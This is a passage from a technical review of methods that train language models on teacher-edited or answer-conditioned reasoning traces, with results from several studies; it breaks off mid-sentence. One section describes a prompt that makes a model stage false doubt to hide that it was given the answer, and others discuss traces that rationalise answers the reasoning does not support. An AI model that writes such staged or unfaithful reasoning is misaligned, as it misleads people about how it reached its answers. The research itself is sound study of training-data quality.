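In the experiments of Goncharov and colleagues, the failures belonged to the teacher. ReDiST, a method that Li, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Answer*, describe, starts from the student's failures instead. The student answers questions from a set of supplied paragraphs, some of them irrelevant. It writes four drafts per question, and the method selects one, preferring drafts with the right answer. What happens next depends on whether the selected draft succeeded:

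- If the draft is right, the teacher revises it. It sees the question, the paragraphs and the draft, but doesn't get the reference answer separately. It removes unsupported claims and spells out the links between facts.
- If the draft is wrong, the teacher repairs it. It also gets the reference answer, with the instruction to treat it as "a checking hint, not evidence" and not to invent facts to support it.

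The teacher writes four versions in either case. A frozen copy of the student is then given the question, the paragraphs and each candidate trace, and predicts the answer. Among the traces that lead it to the right answer, the method keeps the one that makes that answer most probable. If no repair leads to the right answer, the student trains on the answer alone.

For the main experiment, Li and colleagues took 4,000 questions from MuSiQue, a benchmark that requires combining several facts. The student was a Qwen model with 8 billion parameters, and the teacher was one with 14 billion. Of 1,625 failed drafts, 1,004 got a usable repair and 621 became answer-only samples. Each repair appeared four times in the training data. The scores below are the percentage of answers that exactly match the reference on MuSiQue and on 2WikiMultiHopQA (2Wiki), a similar benchmark not used in training.

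| Training data | MuSiQue | 2Wiki |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.2 | 51.6 |
| Reference answers only | 56.2 | 47.9 |
| The student's right traces, unedited | 42.6 | 52.1 |
| The same traces plus STaR-style rationalisations | 51.0 | 61.3 |
| ReDiST | 58.4 | 68.6 |

On MuSiQue, ReDiST's lead over answer-only training is too small to be sure of, since the 95% interval for its score runs from 55.3 to 61.5. On 2Wiki, its lead is well outside the interval. These intervals account only for the choice of test questions, not for how much the scores would vary if Li and colleagues retrained the models.

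Repairing the student's draft seems to work better than writing a new explanation from scratch. When the teacher wrote an explanation without seeing the draft, the scores fell to 55.4 on MuSiQue and 48.3 on 2Wiki. The repairs changed about 30% of the tokens, so this isn't a test of minimal editing.

Li and colleagues also found that students need direct training on the answer. When they kept the same traces but masked the final answers from the loss, the MuSiQue score dropped from 58.4 to 40.4. Training only on the answer tokens, with the traces still visible in context, kept MuSiQue at 57.3 but lowered 2Wiki to 41.7. Together with the answer-only examples of Goncharov and colleagues, these results suggest that some of the gains that papers attribute to rewritten reasoning may come from the answers attached to it.

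### Learning from the failure as it stands

A failure can be useful without any rewriting, provided that training makes it less likely instead of more likely. Setlur, Garg and colleagues, in *RL on Incorrect Synthetic Data Scales the Efficiency of LLM Math Reasoning* (2024), make the best-developed case for this. They use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which takes a preferred text $y^+$ and a rejected text $y^-$ for the same question $x$ and minimises

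$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{p_\theta(y^+\mid x)}{p_0(y^+\mid x)} \;-\; \beta \log\frac{p_\theta(y^-\mid x)}{p_0(y^-\mid x)}\right)$$

Here $p_0$ is the student before this stage of training, $p_\theta$ is the student during it, $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ sets how strongly training keeps the student close to $p_0$. The loss falls as the preferred text becomes more probable relative to the rejected text.

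The obvious approach is to pair a whole right solution with a whole wrong one. Setlur and colleagues found that this was no better than ordinary SFT. If a forty-line solution goes wrong on line thirty, the loss also pushes down the twenty-nine good lines before it. They therefore looked for the step that did the damage. Let $Q(y_{1:i})$ be the probability of reaching the right answer from the first $i$ steps. The advantage of step $i$ is the change it makes:

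$$A_i = Q(y_{1:i}) - Q(y_{1:i-1})$$

A developer can estimate $Q$ by sampling many continuations from the same point and counting how many succeed. If the student solves the pens question 40% of the time from the beginning but only 5% of the time once it has written "18 × 4 = 72", that step has an advantage of −0.35. In the practical version of the method, the rejected text is a wrong solution cut off at the first step from which the student usually fails to recover. Setlur and colleagues prove that an idealised version, in which both texts share the same opening steps, has the same optimum as a form of RL that weights each step by its advantage.

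The experiments used GSM8K and MATH, two students of 7 billion parameters, and problems and solutions from GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Training one student on its own correct solutions improved accuracy as much as doubling the original synthetic dataset would have. Adding its incorrect solutions, step by step, improved accuracy as much as making the original dataset eight times larger would have.

An eightfold saving in data corresponds to a more modest gain in accuracy. With ordinary SFT, the error rate was roughly proportional to $D^{-0.15}$ on GSM8K and $D^{-0.05}$ on MATH, where $D$ is the size of the dataset. Eight times the data therefore removes about 27% of the errors on GSM8K and 10% on MATH. The method also needs many sampled continuations, and it can fail if the student has already memorised its training data. In a toy task of finding paths through a graph, an over-trained student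 did not improve when trained on its failures.

The approach still avoids several difficulties with editing. The failed text is the student's own, nobody has to invent a plausible moment of discovery, and the student isn't trained to write the error. But the approach provides no example of recovery, so a student that never backtracks would have to learn to do so elsewhere.

### When the reasoning supports a different answer

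Editing pipelines can themselves create false labels. The clearest example is the answer swap from the pens table, "18 × 4 = 72. The answer is £24". Training on this sample teaches the student to disregard its own reasoning, because the written steps lead to 72 and the student can lower its loss on "24" by relying more on the question and less on those steps.

Li and colleagues measured something close to this in a control experiment. They turned off repair and trained on the wrong drafts, each followed by the reference answer. The score fell from 68.6 to 62.6 on 2Wiki and from 63.3 to 57.6 on HotpotQA, but only from 58.4 to 57.7 on MuSiQue. MuSiQue's questions are like those in the training set, so a developer who tested only on them would have missed the damage. The control doesn't fully isolate the effect of the swap, because it also put wrong drafts into samples that would otherwise have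 had no reasoning. The student could also find an answer in the supplied paragraphs without using its trace, so a swap may do more harm in maths, where later steps depend on earlier ones.

*Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) describes a more extreme experiment, in which small models were trained on synthetic school maths problems, each paired with the trace of an unrelated problem. The models never wrote a valid trace, but they correctly answered 82% of problems that were no harder than those in training. They had learned to produce answers that their written steps didn't support. The study doesn't rule out useful internal reasoning, and it didn't measure faithfulness.

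Wrong steps can also do harm in an otherwise sound trace. Setlur and colleagues inserted misleading steps into traces that still ended correctly, and the student trained on these traces did worse than the model that generated them.

Swaps should be fairly easy to detect. *Many Paths to the Same Mistake* (2026) proposes a test called forward consistency, for traces that models write to explain a pupil's wrong answer. The researchers hide the final answer, ask a model to continue the reasoning without correcting it, and compare the result with the answer the trace is meant to support. On the pens sample, the model should return 72, which doesn't match the recorded 24. The model must be told not to correct the reasoning, because a capable model might otherwise fix the mistake and return 24, and the swap would go undetected. The reader in ReDiST has this weakness because it sees the question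 and the paragraphs and can find the answer by itself.

### When the reference answer is wrong

A wrong reference answer can lead a teacher to write a coherent argument for a false answer, which forward consistency can't detect. Zelikman and colleagues give an example from CommonsenseQA. Billy buys coffee and waits for his wife to arrive from France, and the question is where he might be. The options include an airport and a train station, but the dataset counts only the train station as correct. If a model sensibly picks the airport, the filter marks the answer wrong. STaR then gives the model "train station" as a hint, asks for the reasoning and saves the result as a correct trace.

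Wrong reference answers can be common. *RREDCoT* (2026) reports that a manual check of open-rs, a collection of maths problems, found "an error rate of 15", presumably per cent. The errors were concentrated in questions that looked easy, had no worked solution and were labelled "hard". Almost all of these had wrong reference answers, and they had seemed hard because models' answers were repeatedly marked wrong against those references.

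This is a particular problem for methods that rescue failures, because the failures contain more than their share of bad labels. Suppose a fraction $e$ of reference answers is wrong, the model solves a fraction $s$ of the remaining questions, and it never happens to agree with a wrong reference. The share of apparent failures that are really labelling errors is then

$$\frac{e}{e + (1-e)(1-s)}$$

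If 5% of the reference answers are wrong and the model solves 80% of the other questions, 21% of its apparent failures are labelling errors. If it solves 95%, the share is 51%. As models improve, a larger share of the samples that developers send for repair are already correct.

No published work seems to measure how often teacher models generate reasoning that supports wrong reference answers, or how this affects student models. The likely effects depend on the method. The table applies to cases where the original trace was sound and its answer correct.

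| Treatment | Likely effect of a wrong reference answer |
|---|---|
| Keep the trace unchanged | The student trains on a sound trace. |
| Discard it | The dataset loses a sound trace. |
| Swap the answer | Sound reasoning ends in a false answer. |
| Explain the reference answer | The teacher argues for a falsehood, and the sample passes the filter. |
| Continue to a correction | The trace abandons sound reasoning for a false conclusion. |
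| Correct without seeing the answer | The sample usually fails the filter, because the teacher would have to reach the false answer by itself. |
| Use it as a negative example | Training makes a sound solution less likely. |

Before asking a teacher to justify a reference answer, a developer could have several strong models answer the question without seeing the reference, then check by hand any reference that none of them matches. This works less well when the references also come from models. Setlur and colleagues assumed that the answers from GPT-4 and Gemini were accurate. An and colleagues sampled three GPT-4 answers to each new question that GPT-4 had written and used the majority answer as the reference. If two of the three answers misread the question in the same way, their wrong answer becomes the reference.

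## What does training on answer-conditioned traces cost the student?

A trace in which a teacher argues for a false answer is plainly bad data. Training on traces written to reach a true answer can also make a student much worse at maths, even though these traces end correctly and may contain no wrong steps.

### The ideal training traces

Suppose a developer only wants the student to become more likely to give the reference answer $a$ to a question $x$. The student can get there through many different traces $z$, so the probability is a sum over all of them:

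$$p_\theta(a\mid x)=\sum_z p_\theta(z\mid x)\,p_\theta(a\mid x,z)$$

Training raises the logarithm of this sum. The gradient of a logarithm is the gradient of the quantity divided by the quantity itself, and $\nabla p = p\,\nabla\log p$, so

$$\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(a\mid x)=\sum_z \underbrace{\frac{p_\theta(z\mid x)\,p_\theta(a\mid x,z)}{p_\theta(a\mid x)}}_{p_\theta(z\mid x,\,a)}\;\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(z,a\mid x)$$

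The last factor is the direction in which ordinary SFT on that trace and answer would move the student. The fraction is a weight, and the weights add up to 1. By Bayes' rule, it is the posterior probability that the student wrote $z$, given that it arrived at $a$. The ideal data are therefore the student's own traces, weighted by how likely each one is to yield the answer. *Training Chain-of-Thought via Latent-Variable Inference* (Phan, Hoffman and colleagues, 2023) derives this result by treating the trace as a latent variable, something that affects the outcome but is missing from the data.

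Answer-blind sampling with a final-answer filter draws from exactly this distribution. A trace enters the dataset if the model writes it, with probability $p_\theta(z\mid x)$, and it then yields the right answer, with probability $p_\theta(a\mid x,z)$. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025) prove the same equivalence in *Variational Reasoning for Language Models*.

Keeping only traces with correct answers removes most guesses, because guesses are usually wrong. Suppose a model derives its answer in 30 of 100 attempts and is right in 80% of those cases. In the other 70 it guesses and is right 10% of the time. The filter keeps 24 derivations and 7 lucky guesses, which raises the share of derivations from 30% to 77%.

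If the prompt includes the answer, a guess no longer fails, because the model can copy the answer and justify it. Even if the model still derives the answer in 30 of 100 traces and guesses in the other 70, all 100 pass, so only 30% of the data are derivations. The hint will probably also make derivations rarer, since the model can pass without one. If it derives the answer in only 10 traces, 90% of the dataset is justified guesses.

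### The case for showing the answer

Lin, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *RAVR*, make the opposite argument. They observe that explaining why an answer is right is often easier than finding it, and they offer a proof that conditioning on the answer improves the average trace. Let $s(z)$ be the probability that trace $z$ yields the right answer, and let $\mu$ be its average over the model's ordinary traces. The average over the posterior is then

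$$\mu+\frac{\mathrm{Var}(s)}{\mu}$$

which is never less than $\mu$. In the example above, it rises from 0.31 to 0.64. *Efficient LLM Reasoning via Variational Posterior Guidance with Efficiency Awareness* (2026) extends the argument to broader measures of a trace's usefulness, provided that they don't tend to fall as correctness rises.

Both proofs are about the posterior, the distribution that blind sampling and filtering already produce. A model with the answer in its prompt samples from a different distribution. Lin and colleagues use the same symbol for both, but the proofs don't show that the two are equal.

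Phan and colleagues tried training a separate model to write traces with the answer in view. In one run, they measured how far its text departed from that of a model that saw only the question. The gap was 0.61 nats (a unit of information) before the final answer and 42.5 nats from the start of the answer onward. The trained model had learned to reason as if it had no hint and then insert the right answer, whether or not the reasoning led there. Training had automatically produced the answer swap shown in the pens table. *Beyond Human Data* (2023), a study of self-training, also reports that rationalisation substantially increased the number of right answers with wrong reasoning in preliminary experiments.

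TRICE, the method Phan and colleagues settled on, uses hints only at the start. It stores one trace per question, initially sampled from a prompt that may include the answer. At each training step, it samples a new trace without showing the answer and replaces the stored one if the new trace is correct. If the student solves a question 31% of the time, TRICE replaces that question's trace about every three attempts, so hinted traces soon remain only for questions the student can't solve.

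With Google's PaLM 2-M as the student, TRICE scored 74.7% on GSM8K, compared with 53.5% for STaR. Hints may not explain the difference, because STaR also trained for many steps on a fixed set of traces and memorised them. Blind sampling with a filter scored higher than both on GSM8K, at 77.9%, but lower than TRICE on a set of 27 other reasoning tasks.

A developer can also train the hinted writer to stay close to the posterior. Zhou and colleagues trained theirs on traces from a question-only model, giving more weight to traces that tended to lead to correct answers. A four-billion-parameter student scored 88.3% on MATH-500, a 500-problem subset of MATH, when the writer's prompt included the answer, and 81.2% when it didn't.

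Lin and colleagues reached 40.9% on a graduate-level science test with a small Qwen model, while the best of the other RL methods they tried reached 35.4%. Their method rewards a hinted trace only if it makes the answer more probable than the model's unaided reasoning does, and it keeps training the model on the question alone. Another term pulls the unaided reasoning towards the hinted reasoning. Removing that term slightly improved the results on maths data, so the gains there may not have come from imitating hinted traces. Many pipelines put the answer in the prompt without any of these safeguards.

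### Changing only the prompt

Lee and colleagues measured how training on answer-conditioned traces affects the student. They had Qwen3-8B, a reasoning model with eight billion parameters, write traces for the same maths problems under two prompts. One gave only the problem, while the other added the reference answer and asked for reasoning that arrives at it. They kept the correct traces for the 935 problems that had one under both prompts, then trained a copy of Qwen3-8B on each set with the same recipe. The scores below are percentages of correct answers, averaged over three training runs.

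| Test | Answer-blind traces | Answer-conditioned traces |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school maths) | 95.4 | 90.5 |
| MATH-500 (competition maths) | 95.1 | 78.9 |
| Minerva (graduate-level science and maths) | 48.7 | 38.5 |
| AIME 2024 and 2025 (harder competition maths) | 71.7 | 44.4 |

Qwen3-8B scored 95.2% on MATH-500 before this training, so training on the blind traces produced no measurable gain, and training on the answer-conditioned traces damaged an ability the model already had. The damage grew with difficulty: both students scored 95.3% on the easiest of the five MATH-500 levels, but on the fourth level the blind-trace student scored 95.6% and the answer-conditioned student 74.2%.

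The conditioned traces were about 5,800 characters shorter on average, which might have explained the loss. Lee and colleagues tested this by cutting each blind trace to the length of its conditioned counterpart while keeping the correct answer. Many of the shortened traces must have broken off mid-argument, yet the student trained on them scored 95.0%.

### Where the answer first appears

The two sets of traces differ visibly in how early they mention the answer. Lee and colleagues define the answer-first rate of a set $C$ as

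$$\mathrm{AFR}(C)=\frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{c\in C}\mathbf{1}\left[\mathrm{pos}(c)<0.2\right]$$

where $\mathrm{pos}(c)$ is the position of the answer's first mention in trace $c$, from 0 at the start to 1 at the end. The rate is thus the share of traces that mention the final answer within their first fifth. It was 26.6% for the blind traces and 47.4% for the conditioned ones. Most of the early mentions in conditioned traces came almost at once, with 41.9% of all conditioned traces giving the answer in their first twentieth. Blind traces presumably do so when a problem is easy and the model spends the rest of the trace checking.

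The wording of the prompt mattered more than the presence of the answer. Lee and colleagues kept the answer visible and changed only the instruction:

| What the prompt contains | Student's score on MATH-500 |
|---|---|
| No answer | 95.1 |
| The answer, with a request to reach it | 78.9 |
| The answer, with an instruction to derive it from scratch and reveal it only at the end | 90.7 |
| The answer, with a neutral instruction ("final-check") | 93.7 |
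| The answer, with a neutral instruction ("out-of-band") | 94.3 |

The derive-first instruction recovered nearly three-quarters of the loss and lowered the answer-first rate to 36.0%. The neutral instructions recovered almost all of the loss, but this may slightly overstate their benefit because those students had a modified training set-up. A blind-trained student scored 96.2% in one run under that set-up. Against that baseline, merely seeing the answer would lower scores by about two or three points.

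Oddly, an explicit order to derive the answer worked less well than a neutral instruction. This is only a guess, but a model that has to withhold the answer until the end may produce an imitation of a search, while a model given a neutral instruction may largely ignore the answer.

Lee and colleagues then split the conditioned traces into two groups by when they first mention the answer and trained a separate student on each group. They also trained students on the blind traces for each group's problems, to control for differences between the problems.

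| Conditioned trace mentions the answer | Problems | Score with blind traces | Score with conditioned traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the first fifth | 438 | 94.0 | 64.2 |
| Later or never | 497 | 94.8 | 86.2 |

These figures come from one training run. In two further runs, the gap between the students trained on conditioned traces was 13 and 18 points rather than 22. Early-answer traces caused most of the harm, even though they were longer than the late-answer ones. Late-answer traces still lowered the score by 8.6 points, so a low answer-first rate doesn't guarantee that traces are safe.

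In the most informative test, the researchers edited each early-answer trace to remove the line that first states the answer, which was usually about 1.4% of the text. Training on the edited traces raised the student's score from 64.2% to 88.8%, closing 83% of the gap with the blind traces. The model had also written the rest of each trace with the answer in view, but most of that text apparently did little harm.

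A plausible explanation is that the early line trains the student to state an answer before it has any grounds for one. For the pens question, such a trace might begin "The answer should be 24, so let me see why". The writer could copy 24 from its prompt, but the student sees only the question, so it learns to guess an answer and then justify it. The answer-only examples in the previous section also train a student to answer without reasoning, yet they often helped, possibly because no reasoning follows the answer, so the student doesn't practise justifying a guess.

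### Wrong derivations and endless ones

The student trained on answer-conditioned traces made more mistakes and more often failed to finish. On problems where both students gave an answer, it scored 9.5 points lower than the blind-trained student. Within a limit of 32,768 tokens, it gave no usable answer to 7.4% of problems, compared with 0.4% for the blind-trained student. Both failures were worse in the smaller Qwen3-4B, which scored 21.1 points lower and gave no usable answer to 12.6% of problems.

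Wrong derivations and reasoning that never stops would both follow from the habit of answering first. In the training traces, an early answer always agrees with the later working because the answer came from the prompt. At test time the early answer is a guess, and the student has had little practice with guesses that don't match the working. It can change the working to match the guess, which makes the derivation wrong, or keep trying to reconcile the two and never stop.

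The students' outputs partly support this account. On MATH-500, the student trained on conditioned traces put its answer in the first fifth of its reasoning 48.7% of the time, compared with 36.5% for the blind-trained one. Among problems that both solved, the rates were 45.4% and 35.6%. However, the student trained on conditioned traces wrote about 29% more text, even though its training traces were shorter. When Lee and colleagues defined "early" by number of characters instead of share of the trace, the gap on solved problems shrank to between two and four percentage points.

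This student also answered early in 74% of its wrong attempts and 45% of its right ones. Answering early could have caused the errors, or hard problems could have caused both the early answers and the errors.

### Predicting the loss in other models

Before any training, researchers can measure how much a model's answer-first rate rises when it sees the answer. Lee and colleagues compared this rise with the eventual loss in eight reasoning models, each trained on its own traces. The last three columns are scores on MATH-500.

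| Model | Rise in answer-first rate (points) | Before training | Blind traces | Conditioned traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 26.6 | 96.0 | 94.0 | 64.8 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 26.2 | 92.6 | 89.6 | 59.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 20.8 | 95.2 | 95.1 | 78.9 |
| Llama-Nemotron-8B | 17.9 | 95.4 | 92.2 | 74.6 |
| GLM-Z1-9B | 11.1 | 94.4 | 94.8 | 82.6 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 11.0 | 79.6 | 89.7 | 82.4 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 9.3 | 88.2 | 92.2 | 83.4 |
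| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | −0.2 | 77.8 | 65.8 | 64.6 |

The correlation between the rise and the loss was 0.96, with a 95% interval from 0.79 to 0.99. For four of the models, the researchers recorded a predicted loss before evaluating the trained students. They predicted 17.4 points for Llama-Nemotron-8B, which lost 17.6, and 24.4 for Qwen3-1.7B, which lost 29.8. The other two predictions were within about two points. All four underestimated the loss.

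These results are strong evidence for a trend but not for an exact formula. Six of the eight rows come from single training runs. A ninth model, Phi-4-reasoning, had by far the largest rise, but both of its trained versions collapsed to under 5% accuracy, so the relation is untested at the high end. Training on blind traces can also lower accuracy. In the last row, R1-Distill-Llama-8B lost 12 points after training on its own blind traces, and only about one more when those traces were answer-conditioned.

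Answer-conditioned traces also hurt the student when the teacher was a different model. Qwen3-8B scored 14.8 points lower when trained on conditioned traces from Llama-Nemotron-8B than on blind traces from the same teacher, and 10.2 points lower when the teacher was GLM-Z1-9B. When Qwen3-8B taught the smaller Qwen3-1.7B, the average drop was 6.9 points, but that average is very uncertain because the three runs gave drops of 16.8 and 4.0 points and a gain of 0.2.

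The result was similar for code. Lee and colleagues showed Qwen3-8B a reference program instead of an answer and kept only solutions that passed the tests, which left 379 matched training problems. On MBPP+, a set of short Python tasks, the student trained on conditioned traces passed 58.8% of the problems, and the student trained on blind traces passed 68.3%. The gap was about the same size on HumanEval+, a second Python test, but it was only 1.6 standard errors there, so chance could account for it. A fragment of the reference program appeared in the first fifth of 13.0% of conditioned traces, compared with 1.3% of blind traces.

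### Rescuing only the failures

Qwen3-8B could solve all 935 problems in the main experiment without help, whereas developers usually turn to hints for problems the model has failed. A hint might be worth some harm to the reasoning if it lets developers train on problems the model can't solve alone.

Lee and colleagues also tested this with a STaR-style mixture of blind successes and hinted rescues. Qwen3-8B scored 95.2% on MATH-500 after training on the blind traces alone and 91.2% after training on the combined set, so adding the rescued traces lowered its score by 4.0 points. They made up 45.8% of the combined set, and a loss in proportion to that share would have been about 7.4 points. The new problems they introduced may have offset part of the harm.

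With R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, hinted traces made up 27.6% of the set and the score fell by 1.5 points, averaged over two runs. A difference that small could be noise. The Qwen3-8B result appears to come from a single run, but it is large compared with the roughly one-point variation between that model's runs in the main experiment.

### A second explanation for the damage

In *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) independently found an even larger loss. They trained R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on 800 of its own correct responses, written either from the question alone (unguided) or with a full correct solution in the prompt (guided). The model scored 92.2% on MATH-500 before training, 90.9% after training on the unguided responses, and 65.5% after training on the guided ones. On AIME 2024, it scored 51.0% after unguided training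 and 20.2% after guided training.

Kim and colleagues attribute the loss to missing expressions of uncertainty. In a separate sample of 100 difficult problems, they counted how often responses used ten words, including "wait", "maybe" and "check". Unguided responses contained 183 of them on average and guided ones 9. They also penalised these words during RL, which made the model's responses shorter and less accurate. This is evidence that the words, or the thinking that goes with them, help the model answer correctly.

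The SFT comparison doesn't separate the effect of uncertainty from that of length, since the guided responses averaged about 2,000 tokens and the unguided ones about 12,000. The hint was also much bigger than a final answer, because the full solution included the long private reasoning that led to it, which the model could condense. When the prompt contained only the short write-up, the responses were nearly as long as unguided ones and still had 160 of the uncertain words.

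The two studies may have found different kinds of damage. In Lee and colleagues' data, removing one line undid most of the harm, which would be hard to explain if the main problem were a lack of hesitation throughout the trace. A writer that sees a complete solution can skip the search altogether, and removing one line wouldn't restore the missing search.

The studies also report different MATH-500 scores for R1-Distill-Qwen-7B before any training, 79.6% in one and 92.2% in the other. Much of the model's apparent ten-point gain from blind traces in the table above may therefore come from how Lee and colleagues ran the test. The comparison between blind and conditioned traces is less vulnerable to this problem because both students took the same test.

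### Students that have less to lose

Most of these students were already strong reasoners, so poor traces could damage skills they already had. In *Stepwise-Querying*, Yu, Wang and Wang (2026) trained two ordinary instruction-following models that don't produce long reasoning by default. They trained each model on either a teacher's reasoning or the teacher's explanations of an answer. They used two teachers and four maths and code tests.

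Training on the teacher's reasoning gave better results than training on explanations in all 16 comparisons, but by only 0.6 to 6.4 points. Every student trained on explanations scored higher than before. For example, with DeepSeek-V4-Pro as the teacher, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct rose from 70.9% on MATH-500 to 72.1% with explanations and 75.3% with reasoning.

Explanations seem to teach a student like this less, without harming it. The same may have been true of the 2022 model that benefited from hints in STaR, since it had little reasoning skill to damage. However, Yu and colleagues don't report matching the two kinds of trace for length, so their comparison is less controlled than Lee and colleagues'.

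Lee and colleagues found no loss on two multiple-choice tests. On GPQA-Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, the student trained on conditioned traces scored 40.2% and the blind-trained one 37.6%. On a sample of MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the conditioned student scored 54.0% and the blind-trained one 54.8%. The researchers conclude that the harm occurs only on tasks that require a derivation.

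That conclusion may be too broad. Before this training, Qwen3-8B scored only 54.9% on the MMLU sample, while a model of the same size and family that Zhou and colleagues trained scored 70.8% on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the test. The students may have done little reasoning on these questions, in which case the tests couldn't have revealed a loss of reasoning ability.

Both students had also trained on maths, so the result shows only that the damage didn't spread to multiple-choice questions, not that a developer can safely train on answer-conditioned traces for such questions. Goncharov and colleagues did train on such traces, and their students got worse on MMLU-Pro.

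## Can rationalisation be prevented when the answer must be shown?

The safest way to avoid rationalisation is to hide the answer from the teacher and filter what it writes. This doesn't work if the teacher can't solve the problem, because none of its attempts will pass the filter. It also fails for open-ended requests, such as a letter of complaint, where a developer may have an excellent response but no record of the thinking behind it. Without seeing that response, the teacher would write a different letter, which a final-answer filter couldn't match to the original. The developer therefore has to show the teacher the finished response and ask for reasoning that leads to it.

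Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied rationalisation when the model is shown the answer in *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation*. They used 10,000 requests from LMArena, a site where people chat with models and compare the replies. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max wrote the reference responses by drafting, scoring and merging candidates over several rounds. A smaller model, Qwen3-4B-Thinking, then wrote reasoning to fit each response.

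### Measuring how much the answer shapes a trace

Peng and colleagues call the influence of a visible answer "anchoring" and measure it in three ways. In the formulas below, $x$ is the question, $a$ the answer or response, and $z$ the trace.

Lexical anchoring is the share of the answer's distinctive words that appear in the trace:

$$A_{\text{lex}}=\frac{\sum_w \mathrm{idf}(w)\,\min\big(n_z(w),\,n_a(w)\big)}{\sum_w \mathrm{idf}(w)\,n_a(w)}$$

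The sums run over content words that appear in the answer but not in the question. Here $n_z(w)$ and $n_a(w)$ are the number of times word $w$ occurs in the trace and the answer, and $\mathrm{idf}(w)$ gives rare words more weight. This measure detects copying but misses paraphrase. It also helps little with the pens question, because a sound derivation and a rationalisation both contain "24".

Trajectory anchoring measures how much the visible answer reduces a model's uncertainty about the next token:

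$$A_{\text{traj}}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big[H\big(p(\cdot\mid x,z_{<t})\big)-H\big(p(\cdot\mid x,a,z_{<t})\big)\Big]$$

$H$ is entropy, which is zero when the model is certain of the next token and grows as more continuations become likely. Peng and colleagues measure the gap at five points in each trace to save computation. The measure can detect dependence on the answer even in a trace that never mentions it. However, it compares how uncertain the model is, not what it predicts. If a model is equally confident that the next number is 72 without the answer and 24 with the answer, the gap is zero.

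Probabilistic anchoring measures how much easier the trace makes it to predict the answer:

$$A_{\text{prob}}=\mathrm{clip}_{[0,1]}\left(\frac{\ell(a\mid x,z)-\ell(a\mid x)}{-\ell(a\mid x)}\right)$$

Here $\ell$ is the average log-probability of the answer's tokens, and the clip keeps the score between 0 and 1. Suppose a model gives "24" a probability of 1/8 from the pens question alone and 0.9 after reading a trace. The surprisal of "24" falls from 3 bits to 0.15, so the score is 0.95. A valid derivation and a trace that opened with "The answer should be 24" would both get that score. In maths, a low score may just mean that the reasoning is bad.

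The third measure therefore means little without a blind baseline. In the chat data, blind traces removed about 0.3% of the surprise in the reference response, and ordinary answer-conditioned traces removed 5.8%. Not all of this difference is leakage, because a request has many good responses, and reasoning that leads to a particular one has to decide some of its content.

### Telling the teacher to keep the answer secret

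Peng and colleagues tried two prompts that forbid the teacher from revealing the answer. One contained three instructions not to state or hint at the solution in the explanation. The other added stronger prohibitions and a threat of punishment "by the Almighty Ruler". The table also includes their own method, in which the model plans first. Scores are rescaled so that 50 is the median of the four methods. For the last two measures, 0 is the score of blind traces.

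| Prompt | Lexical | Trajectory | Probabilistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 41.9 | 47.5 | 52.3 |
| Suppression | 40.2 | 52.5 | 50.6 |
| Stronger suppression | 40.5 | 52.7 | 49.4 |
| Skeleton first | 30.3 | 33.3 | 40.8 |

The stronger suppression prompt slightly reduced word overlap, from 41.9 to 40.5, but raised trajectory anchoring from 47.5 to 52.7. Before rescaling, the entropy gap grew from 0.315 to 0.347. The answer had more influence on how the model wrote the traces, even though they looked slightly less dependent on it.

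Peng and colleagues compare this with the psychologist Daniel Wegner's theory of ironic processes. People who try not to think of a white bear think of it more, because they have to keep checking for the thought. For language models this is only an analogy. It predicts that a model under suppression should attend more to the answer and represent it more strongly in its activations, but Peng and colleagues leave those tests to future work. A simpler explanation is that a model that can't name its conclusion alludes to it instead, and the allusions are hard to predict without knowing the conclusion.

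The increase isn't well established. When Qwen3-8B did the scoring, trajectory anchoring rose only from 49.6 to 50.4. The word-overlap scores were identical to those in the table, so this check apparently rescored the same traces. Two other prompts, whose labels suggest they were also forms of suppression, scored slightly below the neutral prompt. An earlier version of the study used a different measure, based on how uncertainty varied along a trace, and the increase mostly disappeared after recalibration. Peng and colleagues had good reason to replace that measure, because it was sensitive to length, but the result clearly depends on the choice of measure. The evidence that suppression fails to remove dependence on the answer is stronger than the evidence that it increases that dependence.

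In maths, Lee and colleagues recovered most of the lost accuracy by instructing the model to derive the answer first and reveal it only at the end. The two results may be compatible, because a model can easily hold back a single number until the last line, but a chat response supplies material for every step of the reasoning.

Developers use suppression in practice. *SkillFactory* (2025) includes a prompt that gives a model the correct answer to hard questions and forbids any mention of the hint. The prompt suggests that the model write "However, this does not feel right... maybe I should try again" and then reason towards the hinted answer. A filter removes responses that contain the word "hint". This produces staged doubt, where the model appears to discover an error in order to hide where the answer came from.

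*Cybersecurity Detection Classification with Reasoning-enabled Language Models* (2026) reports that the model often justified its verdict by saying, in effect, that the answer was provided and therefore correct. The researchers wrote a more detailed prompt and had a judge model keep only rationalisations that read as independent analysis. This filter removes the worst samples, but it selects for traces that look independent, and the model can make a trace look more independent without relying any less on the answer.

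### Planning the steps before writing them

Skeleton-guided generation gives the teacher something to do other than avoid the answer. The teacher first writes a numbered plan, with one line per step. Each line has a tag from a list of eight: plan, retrieve, infer, evaluate, summarise, branch, reflect or backtrack. It also has a mark for how much detail the step deserves and a short description of the operation, without its result. The teacher then writes one paragraph of reasoning for each line. A skeleton for the pens question might be:

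```
1. [PLAN][LOW]  Identify the quantity the question asks for.
2. [RETR][HIGH] Note how many items the stated price covers.
3. [INFR][HIGH] Convert the order into units that match the price.
4. [INFR][LOW]  Scale the price by the number of units.
5. [EVAL][HIGH] Check that the price and the order use the same unit.
6. [SUMM][LOW]  State the total cost.
```

The paragraph for line 3 could read "The price covers three pens, so I need the number of groups of three, and 18 ÷ 3 = 6." This plan would work for any order and any price, so it reveals little about the answer, 24. A line such as "divide by three, then multiply by four" would let the reader calculate the answer.

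The teacher can see the answer during both stages, which limits what the method can guarantee. Peng and colleagues split the information that a trace carries about the answer into two parts, where $S$ is the skeleton and $I$ is mutual information, the amount that one thing reveals about another:

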